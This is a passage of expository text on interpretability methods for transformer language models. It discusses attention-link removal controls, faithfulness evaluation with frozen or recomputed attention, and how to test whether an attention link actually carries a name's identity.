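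Researchers who claim that removing a link would change the output have to remove it or show that the estimate is accurate for such links. They should also say how the link is removed, since setting its weight to zero can have a different effect from blocking it before softmax. A good control removes links of similar weight in the same layers. The blocking experiments on label words included a similar control, but it used random words without matching their attention weights.

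*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* separates two effects that removal tests often combine. One version of its test removes some words and lets the model recompute its attention. The other keeps the attention weights frozen, so it mostly measures the loss of the information those words carried. An explanation that predicts the result with frozen attention can fail when attention is recomputed, if the model can get the same information from the remaining words.

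Wahba and colleagues, for example, make a claim about removal that goes beyond a map. When a model writes "a horse", WISH's map for "a" already highlights the horse. They deleted the regions highlighted for such function words and found that the probability of the following noun fell more than when they deleted regions highlighted for other function words. The probability of the function word itself also fell. The region therefore affects both words, but the test doesn't show whether the model had already chosen the noun when it wrote "a" or only needed to know that a single object was coming.

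Explaining how the model computes the answer requires a hypothesis about what each part does, which should predict what happens when one specific piece of information changes and the rest stays the same. Gao and Gao came close to this standard when they changed the labels and the demonstration sentences separately and traced the effects to the values and keys of the label tokens. A large effect from cutting the links would not have distinguished the role of the values from that of the keys.

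A model's accuracy also doesn't reveal how it works. Wen and colleagues, whose work Lopardo and colleagues review, found that transformers trained on a simple language of nested brackets can reach very different solutions. A layer's attention pattern can even be nearly random while the model remains accurate. An explanation that sounds right for the task may therefore be wrong for a particular model.

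Many papers describe attention-gradient scores as "information flow", which suggests more than influence. Information about a word flows through a link only if what the link carries depends on that word and later layers respond to the difference. A link can have a large score because it carries the same useful vector for every word, as would happen if a bias supplied most of the value vector. A link that carries the correct name can also score close to zero if a second link supplies the same name and later layers have saturated.

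On the Mary-and-John prompt, a researcher could test for information flow by replacing only the vector that a Name Mover reads from "Mary" with the one it would read from "Anna". If the logit of "Anna" then rises and that of "Mary" falls, the link from "Mary" to the Name Mover carries the identity of the name. If cutting the link changes the output but swapping the vector doesn't, the link affects the output without carrying the name's identity.
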